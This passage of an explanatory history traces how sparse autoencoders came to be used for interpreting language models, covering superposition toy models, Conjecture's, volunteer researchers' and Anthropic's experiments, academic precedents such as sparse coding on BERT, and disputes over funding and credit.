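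PCA does better than a sparse autoencoder when every component or feature is replaced. PCA describes an activation completely, so replacing all its components turns the original activation into the counterfactual one. A sparse autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error, x − x̂, which the edit doesn't change, so part of the original activation remains even when F contains every feature. Sparser dictionaries had larger errors and ended further from the target.

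The experiment gave the team causal evidence, which the 2022 report did not have for any language model. But it covered a single task, and the only established method in the comparison was PCA, which had scored below ICA for interpretability. The team expected the result to carry over to similar tasks but said this needed more work.

### The apostrophe feature

The paper's most detailed example is feature 556, which responds to apostrophes. The team found it by running a sentence that ended in "Dave" and an apostrophe through the model and checking which features were most active on the last token. Nearly all of the feature's strong activations fell on apostrophes, while the weaker ones included other punctuation. The residual stream dimension that best represented apostrophes also responded to many other tokens, particularly at medium strengths.

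The researchers then lowered the activation along the feature's direction until the feature was no longer active, and compared the model's predictions before and after. The prediction that fell most was "s", the letter that follows an apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's". So the feature detects some apostrophes, and the model uses it to predict the "s" that follows. The dictionary has separate features for the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't".

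The team went looking for an apostrophe feature, so the case shows that clean features exist but not how common they are. It is still a much stronger demonstration than the one in the 2022 report, because anyone could download the same model and the team's code and check the result.

### What remained unsolved

In their forum summary, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), the researchers said their dictionaries did not capture all the features. Replacing Pythia-70M's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions had noticeably worsened the model's predictions. In preliminary work on GPT-2 small, they reduced the added perplexity to 2.6 by training the autoencoder to preserve the model's output as well as its activations.

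MLP layers also remained difficult. Many directions learned there never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many directions as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. The April update and the first replications had seemed to find many more features than neurons in MLP layers, but in models far smaller than Pythia-70M.

### The people and the money

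According to the forum summary, the work took three main researchers four months. Cunningham handled the automated scores and the MLP results, Aidan Ewart the name-changing experiment, and Riggs the individual features and the parenthesis example. All three listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Cunningham also listed MATS, and Ewart the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Robert Huben listed no institution, and Sharkey was at Apollo Research.

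Philanthropy paid for much of their time. In the paper's acknowledgments, Riggs credited the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce large-scale risks, and Huben credited a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cunningham credited MATS, with money from AI Safety Support. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists three awards from October 2023: $40,000 to Riggs (under the name Logan Smith), $35,923 to Cunningham and $7,929 to Ewart. These awards came a month after the paper, so their total of about $84,000 is not what the paper cost, although Cunningham's award was partly for drafting the paper.

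The fund had by then paid Riggs $40,000 every six months for two years. In its write-up, the fund describes one of these stipends as money for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and does not mention sparse autoencoders. It seems to have backed a researcher who later found this problem, rather than a method it had picked in advance.

Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the write-up, counted the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. An unnamed senior figure in the field who had seen a draft objected that only Anthropic's study gave other researchers enough evidence to justify extending the method. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. The low scores and weak results in later layers partly support the objection. The name-changing experiment counts against it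 because it tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour, not just whether people could understand them.

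## The case that Anthropic set the agenda

The Conjecture researchers, whose report gave the volunteers of 2023 their method, took their problem from Anthropic. Three months before that report, Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated superposition in small networks, argued that undoing it could help to show that an AI system is safe, and named three ways to undo it. One was to leave the network as it is and use sparse coding to find its features. In a comment published with a later version of the Elhage paper, the Conjecture researchers Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that the paper's results and "the strategic picture it paints" had inspired their work. They had aimed to address some of the difficulties it listed for sparse coding.

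This is direct testimony that Anthropic caused others to take up the problem, and it comes from the people who would lose the most credit by it. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI and Tom McGrath at DeepMind also reproduced some of the experiments from an early draft, so people at both companies were working with superposition before the Conjecture report existed. The strongest version of this view is that outside researchers carried out one item of a programme that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic then produced the study that persuaded the field.

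### How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

The toy model in the September 2022 paper is a sparse autoencoder turned inside out. A sparse autoencoder takes a short list of numbers and looks for the long list of features behind it. The toy model starts from a long list x of n features, squeezes it into a short list h of m numbers, and rebuilds the features from that:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

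Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. In the training data, each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with a larger weight on more important features.

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

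The smallest case shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose that two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, have to share a single number h. The network can devote h to x₁ and always guess the average value for x₂. Alternatively, it can store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read one from the positive side and the other from the negative side:

x₁′ = ReLU(h),  x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

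If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. The arrangement fails only when both features are present. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and the squared error is 0.5.

If each feature is present with probability p, the shared arrangement has an average error of p²/3, because it errs only when both features are present. The dedicated arrangement has an average error of p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the feature it ignores. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7. For features present a tenth of the time, the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031, so sharing has roughly one-ninth the error.

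As features become rarer, the better of these two arrangements changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change and found similar jumps in their trained networks. This gave them some hope, because a sharp boundary implies that superposition disappears completely under some conditions. McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the offset b, and found that some of the transitions are gradual.

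Toy models can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If each neuron served only one feature, every feature would need two neurons, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were sparse, the networks handled more features than they had neurons by mixing several in each neuron. If large models do the same, a researcher cannot follow their computations neuron by neuron.

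Researchers still use the toy model because they know its correct decomposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses it to test a method that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations.

### Why the paper tied superposition to safety

A developer may want to know that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, but tests can cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Elhage and colleagues proposed listing every feature in a model, so that a researcher could make claims about everything it represents, including things nobody had thought to look for. In a network without superposition, each neuron represents one feature, so a list of the neurons is also a list of the features. Because this is no longer true under superposition, Elhage and colleagues defined a solution to superposition as any method that lets researchers enumerate the features.

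Anthropic's researchers did not expect a complete list of a model's features to show that it has no feature for deception, since a model that understands the world has to represent unpleasant behaviour too. A more plausible claim would be that the features for deception play no part in certain computations. Showing this would require knowing how features connect as well as what they are, so a complete list would be only the first step.

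### Three approaches and their difficulties

The first approach was to build models without superposition. This is easy in the toy model, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the error. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted a large loss of performance in real language models, where many features are extremely rare. It gave the example of people of modest prominence, including several of its authors, whom models know about even though they presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. The paper suggested that mixture-of-experts models might reduce the loss. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation and have less need to share neurons between features.

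The second approach was to train an ordinary model and afterwards find an overcomplete basis, meaning a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions. This leaves the model's performance untouched. The authors described it as a fairly standard sparse coding problem and foresaw four difficulties:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for.
- The directions found are not part of the network's visible structure, as neurons are, which puts another layer between the researcher and the computation.
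- For a large model, one might have to factor a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something a thousand times larger, a kind of engineering that laboratories were not set up for.
- Whatever superposition the model has is fixed by the time the analysis starts, whereas a researcher who intervenes during training can use the cost of interference to reduce it.

The third approach combined the other two by changing the model enough to reduce superposition, or to make the basis easier to find, and then decomposing what remained.

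The Conjecture report fits the second approach closely. Its three methods for estimating the size of a dictionary all address the first difficulty on the list, and the concern about cost in the report repeats the third. But "Toy Models of Superposition" did not single out this approach. Its closing list of open questions described how to control whether superposition occurs at all as the most important one in practice, and that question belongs to the first approach. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer, who had also co-written the September paper with Elhage, took up the first approach and designed toy networks whose neurons each had one meaning. The September paper made superposition a shared problem, but it did not steer people towards one solution.

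### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

Anthropic's researchers spent much of the following year on the first approach. They expected it to reduce performance but thought it the cleanest option for research. Bricken and colleagues reported in October 2023 that it had failed for a more basic reason. One of them, Brian Chen, had trained models in which neurons typically fired alone, so that superposition was impossible, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

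In their example with one on–off neuron and four equally common features, the loss is about 0.82 if the neuron fires for one feature and 0.69 if it fires for two. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because a language model's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct next token, and this loss heavily penalises a spread-out guess. Squared error does not penalise such a guess as heavily, and the two neurons would tie if the loss were the squared distance between the model's four predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest). With a neuron that fires only for A, the model would make no error on A and an error of (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔ on each of the others, for an average of ½. With a neuron that fires for both A and B, the error would always be (½)² + (½)² = ½.

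Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons fully readable, because language models do not train on squared error. A sparse autoencoder does, so its hidden units are under less pressure to merge features. The four-feature example covers only a single neuron, and the conclusion about language models in general rests on that example and Chen's experiments. That evidence was still enough for Anthropic to move its effort to the second approach.

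### Why they chose a weak algorithm

Before settling on sparse autoencoders, the team tried classical dictionary-learning methods on toy problems and small image-recognition models, and found that these methods overfit badly. The team also needed a method that scales, and worried that a stronger algorithm might find features the model itself cannot access. This concern goes back to the 2022 paper, which noted that a network layer is a much less powerful decoder than compressed sensing algorithms.

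Bricken and colleagues gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, whereas the volunteers had used the same weights for both. They found that when several features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which helps keep one feature from activating its neighbours. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model for a comment published with the paper. He found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. That may explain why the volunteers had lost some accuracy on MLP layers by sharing weights.

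### The model and the training run

The team studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Such a model is very weak, but experimenting on it takes little compute, and each feature's effect on the output is easy to calculate because it is nearly proportional to the feature's strength. However, the results might not carry over to deeper models. Bricken and colleagues said they were more confident that they would because others had found interpretable features in multilayer models. This reliance on outside work counts against the idea that Anthropic's study persuaded people without help.

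Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders on about 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as the volunteers had used in a single run, and found that more data made the features sharper. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 directions, eight for each neuron.

Dead units had cost the volunteers much of their MLP dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues recycled them in six steps:

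1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every unit that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. Give each activation a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss, so that the worst-described ones are the likeliest.
4. For each dead unit, draw one activation, scale it to length 1 and make it the unit's new direction in the dictionary.
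5. Point the unit's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length for living units, and set its threshold to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for the changed weights.

Each dead unit restarts on something the dictionary represents poorly. Its small encoder weights make it fire weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to the rest of the network. The procedure still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and using it too often made training fail.

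In the finished dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 units were dead. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and looked like by-products of training. That left 3,636 features, about seven per neuron, whereas the volunteers had sometimes ended up with fewer usable features than neurons. The two groups studied different models, so resampling may not explain all of the improvement. Nanda's replication suggests that the problem persisted, since more than half of his features fired very rarely and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction.

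### Human and automated ratings

Jermyn, by then a co-author at Anthropic, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, to judge the typical feature. The team divided each one's activations into bands from weak to strong so that the ratings would not depend on the strongest activations alone. Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, giving each band up to 14 points for confidence in an interpretation, how well the activating text and the predicted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was.

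The median band for a feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could form no hypothesis about it. The difference is far larger than in the volunteers' automated scores, but Jermyn was the only rater and was also an author of the paper. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones did, which could mean that the learned directions are slightly inaccurate.

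For a larger sample, the team had Anthropic's model Claude describe each feature and then predict its activations from the description. The volunteers had done much the same with OpenAI's models, but the team used examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

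Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that the volunteers had left out. They shuffled the language model's weights, which destroys everything it has learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. In the test of predicting activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on one particular token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to describe. A high score on this test therefore does not show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

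The other two tests did distinguish the real model from the shuffled one. Jermyn rated the real one higher, and in the test of which tokens a feature promotes, Claude did no better than chance on the shuffled one. The token test is more informative because the autoencoder trains only on activations, not on the model's output. If a feature's effect on the output fits the text that activates it, the fit must come from the model.

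### Testing the Arabic-script feature

The team tested four features in much greater depth: those for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols). They chose these because a program can check whether a text belongs to each category, so they are not typical features.

The feature fires mostly, but not only, on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active.

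The feature does not fire on all Arabic script. Its correlation with an automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. In several examples it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but another feature fired in exactly those places. When the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, this feature fires on the second and a different feature fires on the first.

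To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers removed it from each activation. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The researchers also fixed the feature at its highest recorded value and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue. Instead, it generated text that matched their interpretation of the feature.

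At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the Arabic feature's direction. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The neuron that follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

The team tested whether the Arabic feature occurs in another model by training a second language model from a different random starting point, then training a second dictionary on that model. One feature in the second dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The models had the same design and training data, so this is a modest test, but it rules out that the features are accidents of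 one training run.

The volunteers had run several of these tests on their own examples. Anthropic ran the whole series on a single feature, quantified the results, and put up a public website where anyone could inspect the thousands of other features.

### How many features there are, and how much they explain

The researchers found that larger dictionaries divided one feature into several, which they called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 directions had one feature for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three. Of the three, one fired on letters, another fired on digits, and the last seemed to have no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They concluded that there may be no correct number of features to find, and that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one. If so, the dictionary size that the Conjecture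 researchers had tried hard to estimate matters less than they thought. Splitting could also be partly an effect of the L1 penalty, because one feature for "the" in physics texts is a sparser description than separate features for "the" and for physics. The dictionaries contained many such combined features.

To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captures, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and compared the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

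share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The main dictionary recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 directions and a weak penalty recovered 94.5%. Both figures overstate how well the method works. They are measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which is especially damaging, and the authors acknowledged in an appendix that the percentage is an overestimate. The authors had reached similarly high values just by training a new model with a small MLP layer. The calculation also counts every feature, including those nobody can interpret.

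Anthropic said in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder for one layer of 10,000 neurons, with a hundred directions per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters. They warned, as the Conjecture researchers had, that training it might cost more than training the original model. Anthropic had by then ruled out models without superposition, and unlike a start-up or a group of volunteers, it could pay for the engineering, which it pursued in 2024.

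### What the September 2022 paper had not shown

Anthropic's paper explains why people were working on superposition at the end of 2022, but not why they came to use sparse autoencoders. It listed sparse coding as one of three options, did not choose an algorithm for it, and gave readers reason to expect a huge and unfamiliar computation. Nobody yet knew whether an algorithm that needed little computation would recover the right features, and a researcher who doubted it had good reason to work on one of the other options. Conjecture's experiment on artificial data showed that a sparse autoencoder could do so, at least in easy cases. When Elhage and colleagues later added a passage on sparse coding to the Anthropic paper, they cited Conjecture's success with a sparse autoencoder.

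Anthropic might well have found the answer without Conjecture, since its researchers were testing sparse autoencoders alongside other methods. Bricken and colleagues described those early tests but gave no dates, so it is unclear from their account whether the company had a working autoencoder before December 2022.

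## The case that the method came from academic research

Other researchers invented sparse coding and applied it to a language model before either Conjecture or Anthropic did. Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to study vision, and by 2016 computer scientists were using it to separate the meanings of words. In 2021 a group from Facebook AI Research, Berkeley and New York University used it to find readable features in BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. The strongest version of this view is that whichever of Conjecture and Anthropic had the first working sparse autoencoder in 2022 deserves credit only for bringing a known method to a new audience. Bricken and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that their way of decomposing an activation was "not new".

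### From images to word meanings

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary on small patches of natural photographs, so that each patch was roughly a sum of a few dictionary elements. The learned elements were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. In a 1997 paper they used a dictionary with more elements than the input had dimensions, just as a layer can have more features than neurons.

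Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. A word has only one embedding, however many meanings it has. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, Arora and colleagues proved that this embedding is approximately a weighted average of the embeddings that the separate meanings would have had, with weights equal to how often each meaning occurs. If "tie" meant a piece of clothing three-quarters of the time and a drawn match otherwise, then

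v(tie) ≈ ¾ v(clothing) + ¼ v(match)

"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" (2016) described the meanings of an ambiguous word as lying in "linear superposition" within its embedding, six years before Anthropic's paper on toy models. To test this, the researchers merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and trained new embeddings. With ten pairs, the predicted and actual embeddings of the merged words had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

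The equation alone does not determine a word's meanings, because infinitely many sums produce the same embedding. Arora and colleagues therefore made all words share one dictionary of about 2,000 directions in the 300-dimensional embedding space, and allowed each word to use at most five. For "tie", the algorithm found directions for clothes, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wires and, mistakenly, opera singers.

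They chose the dictionary size by running the algorithm several times from random starting points. Most directions in one dictionary closely matched a direction in another, and merging two dictionaries gave one of about the same size. Conjecture relied on the same kind of agreement when it compared dictionaries of different sizes.

Other researchers had meanwhile developed the autoencoder itself. *Position* describes a 2011 version with an L1 penalty and the k-sparse autoencoder of Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey (2013), which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest hidden activations. If the activations are 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1 and K is 2, they become 5, 3, 0 and 0. This lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, and it removes the penalty on activation strength that causes shrinkage. OpenAI adopted this rule in 2024. *xSense* (2018) had already trained a sparse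 encoder on word embeddings and linked its decoder to the directions that Arora and colleagues found. But these embeddings give a word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas a language model's activations change with the context.

### A dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, took the step from embeddings to a transformer's activations. Olshausen was one of the four authors, and they cited the work on word embeddings as their model, so the line of descent is explicit. They assumed that each activation x is a sum of a few directions, plus a little noise ε:

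x = Φα + ε, with no entry of α below zero

The columns of Φ are the directions, which they called transformer factors, and the entries of α are their strengths. For a given dictionary, the strengths are the non-negative numbers that minimize

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

This is the loss of the sparse autoencoder, apart from a factor of ½ that only changes the scale of λ. The difference lies in how one finds the strengths. A sparse autoencoder computes them in a single step, but Yun and colleagues searched for them afresh for every activation. Training alternated between two operations:

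1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find the strengths for a batch of 200 activations, using 1,000 steps of an iterative algorithm called FISTA.
2. Hold the strengths fixed and adjust the dictionary slightly to reduce the reconstruction error, giving common words less weight so that "the" and "a" do not dominate.

They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27.

Yun and colleagues trained one dictionary for all of BERT's layers. Each layer adds its output to what it receives, so they expected information from early layers to persist in later ones. A shared dictionary let them follow one direction, or factor, through the model. They averaged each factor's 1,000 largest strengths at every layer to see where it peaked. Factors that peaked early usually corresponded to one meaning of a word, while those that peaked after the sixth layer tended to capture patterns in phrases or longer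 passages. The volunteers of 2023 trained a separate dictionary for each layer. In 2024, other researchers returned to the shared dictionary with multi-layer sparse autoencoders.

Factor 30 responds to "left" as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". At the input to the first layer, its strongest examples also included "left hand" and "left wing", but by layer 4 they all had the sense of leaving. The researchers tested the factor on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. They measured how well the verb was identified using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A classifier that used only the strength of factor 30 at layer 4 scored 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger.

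The comparison favours the factor, because the two taggers have to handle every word in the language, whereas this classifier used labelled examples of one word that the researchers had chosen. It still shows that sparse coding had isolated a distinction a reader would recognise, without anyone specifying it in advance.

Another factor, Factor 51, responds to the possessive "'s", much like the apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues described two years later. The researchers also tested their interpretation of Factor 35, which responds to runs of adjectives, by altering sentences. Its strength was 9.5 in a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. It was 9.2 when they substituted other flattering adjectives, 5.3 when they masked most of the adjectives, and zero in an unrelated sentence. They put their factors on an interactive website, as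 Anthropic did with its features in 2023.

### What the 2022 and 2023 work added

Yun and colleagues showed what text activates a factor, but they did not test whether changing factors inside BERT changed its predictions. The volunteers later ran this kind of test in their name-changing experiment, and Anthropic did so with the Arabic-script feature. Yun and colleagues' 2021 evidence also covered fewer factors. For ten phrase-level factors, which they chose themselves, they counted how many of the 200 strongest examples fitted their description. The volunteers' automated scoring covered far more features, but it needed GPT-4, which did not exist in 2021.

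The learned encoder made the method much faster. Yun and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 200, or 40 million activations, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card. The volunteers processed up to 50 million in under an hour. The encoder does not account for the whole difference, because the volunteers had a data-centre card and used somewhat shorter activations than BERT's. But at Yun and colleagues' 2021 pace, Anthropic's 8 billion activations would have taken about 400 days on a single card.

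The saving makes the estimated strengths less accurate, as the earlier example with three directions in a plane shows. When features 1 and 2 were both active at strength 1, the one-step encoder gave each a strength of ½. Minimizing Yun and colleagues' loss with λ = 0.05 gives 0.9 for each. But Anthropic's objection to stronger algorithms also applies to the search in the 2021 paper.

*xSense* had already used a learned encoder on word embeddings, so what was new in 2022 was proposing one for a language model's activations and showing that it could recover known features. The recovery also had some precedent. The Conjecture report cited a textbook proof by John Wright and Yi Ma that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover the true features, and 2022 work in which James Whittington and colleagues showed that autoencoders recover them under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negativity.

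Anthropic added to the theory by explaining why a network would need such a dictionary. Arora and colleagues had explained why the embedding of an ambiguous word is a sum of its meanings, and Yun and colleagues had extended the idea to transformers by analogy. Neither group explained when a network gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, or connected this to why its neurons are hard to read. Anthropic did both with its toy models in September 2022. Yun and colleagues had offered the dictionary as a visualization tool, but it now became a possible solution to a problem that was holding up other research.

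The purpose changed too. Yun and colleagues wanted to discover linguistic structure that researchers would not think to test for. The Conjecture researchers decided whether to continue based on their AI safety goals, and the volunteers hoped for models that people could inspect and steer. The new purpose gave people a reason to spend time and money on the algorithm, but it did not improve the algorithm itself.

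### The charge of rediscovery

Researchers who had studied language models for years before 2022 complained that newcomers from AI safety were repeating their work. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the problem to two communities that developed separately. One formed around 2016 within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, and had its own workshop by 2018. The other began in 2020 with work on image models at OpenAI, then moved to language models without engaging with the first. Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its research on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, where many NLP researchers never saw it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write of the older community that current research is often "reinventing their methods and rediscovering their findings", and they call sparse coding a "longstanding interest"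 of that community.

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made a similar criticism from within AI safety. His series of posts on interpretability, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023) that May, came before both of that year's main papers on sparse autoencoders. Machine-learning researchers had long studied a closely related problem, which they called disentanglement. In a reply to a reader, posted as scasper, Casper accepted that reframing an idea can be productive, but thought the safety community's work on superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity".

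The charge of failing to give credit is mostly unfair when applied to sparse autoencoders. The Conjecture report cited Olshausen and Field and other classic work on sparse coding. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the literature on disentanglement and earlier uses of dictionary learning on neural networks. The volunteers acknowledged the paper on BERT. None of them claimed to have invented sparse coding. Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are about other methods, such as probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier on a model's activations.

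However, the Conjecture report cited neither Arora and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues, the closest precedents in language, and this omission probably delayed the work. The report evaluated its language-model dictionaries only with statistics. Yun and colleagues had already read the text that activated each factor, in a model more than three times as large, and found clear meanings. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took that step only after the report.

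Later researchers missed a lesson about controls as well. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had found by 2019 that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Anyone who knew this would have wanted to test a sparse autoencoder on an untrained network. Anthropic ran a control like this in 2023, using shuffled weights, but the volunteers ran no such control.

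Defenders of the newer community also answered the charge by arguing that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts. The name-changing experiment partly supports them, since it went beyond what Yun and colleagues had done. But NLP researchers had already intervened on models to check interpretations in many studies of single neurons. The two communities have since drawn closer. Saphra co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) whose first author helped organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

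Academic researchers therefore have the best claim to the method, but a weaker claim to setting the agenda. Applying sparse coding to superposition depended on earlier research into sparse coding, which both Conjecture and Anthropic knew. But there is no sign that the work on BERT prompted either of them to begin. That work may have been little known even among NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers as examples of their field's interest in sparse coding, and the list includes neither the BERT work nor the study of word meanings. Despite their criticism, they attribute the surge of work on sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's 2023 results, and they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular.

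## Whether the outside work changed what the laboratories did

Sparse coding had been public for a quarter of a century when Anthropic took it up, so its academic origin does not explain why the company did so when it did. Either the outside reports prompted the laboratories to use it, or the laboratories were already moving toward it. The evidence comes from papers, forum comments and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), informal research notes that the company published between its two main papers.

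| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic name sparse coding as one of three ways to undo superposition |
| 13 December 2022 | Conjecture posts its report on sparse autoencoders |
| Between then and May 2023 | Tristan Hume of Anthropic comments under the report |
| 30 April 2023 | Sharkey and colleagues release follow-up results from January and February |
| May 2023 | Anthropic announces that it is concentrating on dictionary learning |
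| 2 June 2023 | Volunteers reproduce Conjecture's experiment and mention that Trenton Bricken has done the same at Anthropic |
| 5 and 17 July 2023 | Volunteers post features from Pythia-70M, then automated scores |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues publish the volunteers' paper |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues publish Anthropic's study |
| 7 October 2023 | Robert Huben compares the two teams' methods |

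The outside researchers published almost ten months before Anthropic did, so they did not get the method from Anthropic's study. But the order of publication doesn't rule out that Anthropic was already using the method privately.

### What Anthropic was already doing

Hume's comment under the Conjecture report is the best evidence that Anthropic had already begun similar work. He praised the report and wrote that his team had recently been doing "very similar things", including training autoencoders to find sparse codes for activations. He was in a position to know, because he led an early version of Anthropic's dictionary-learning project before handing it to Tom Henighan, according to Bricken and colleagues' statement of contributions.

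Hume's comment dates from May 2023 at the latest, because he described a score for dictionaries that his team had been using instead of Conjecture's MMCS, and Anthropic was using MMCS by then. If he wrote the comment within days of the report, Anthropic must have had its autoencoders first, but if he wrote it months later, his team could in principle have started after reading the report.

The second possibility is unlikely, because a team that had learned the method from the report would probably have begun with the report's tools. Hume's team had its own score and its own way of choosing the autoencoder's starting weights, which resembled principal component analysis. It had not looked at any of Conjecture's three methods for estimating dictionary size, and Conjecture's choice of starting weights was new to Hume.

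Hume also mentioned experiments on one-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits, where a person can view each learned direction as a picture. Bricken and colleagues did not date Anthropic's early tests. Going by Hume's comment, Anthropic ran at least some of them before the summer of 2023, and probably before it had learned much from Conjecture.

However, Anthropic was not far ahead. Hume's team could see a clear bend in the loss at the right settings on artificial data, but had found none on real data. Conjecture had run into the same difficulty with its language model. Both groups had a method that worked on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, but neither could tell whether it worked on real data.

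### Trenton Bricken's part

The case for influence rests largely on Bricken. According to the October 2023 paper, he was the first to implement sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. He had also commented on a draft of the Conjecture report, and he later reproduced its experiment on artificial data. If an idea passed from Conjecture to Anthropic, it most likely came through him.

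But Bricken had another source for the idea. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that he was working on sparsity in neural networks when he met Hume by chance at a conference. Anthropic was then designing networks whose neurons fire rarely. Bricken sent Hume drafts of his paper, which led to a residency at the company and then a permanent job. During the same period he became a visiting researcher at Berkeley and worked on sparse coding with Bruno Olshausen, who had helped invent it. Bricken said that his own research and that of Anthropic's interpretability team had seemed to be "running in parallel".

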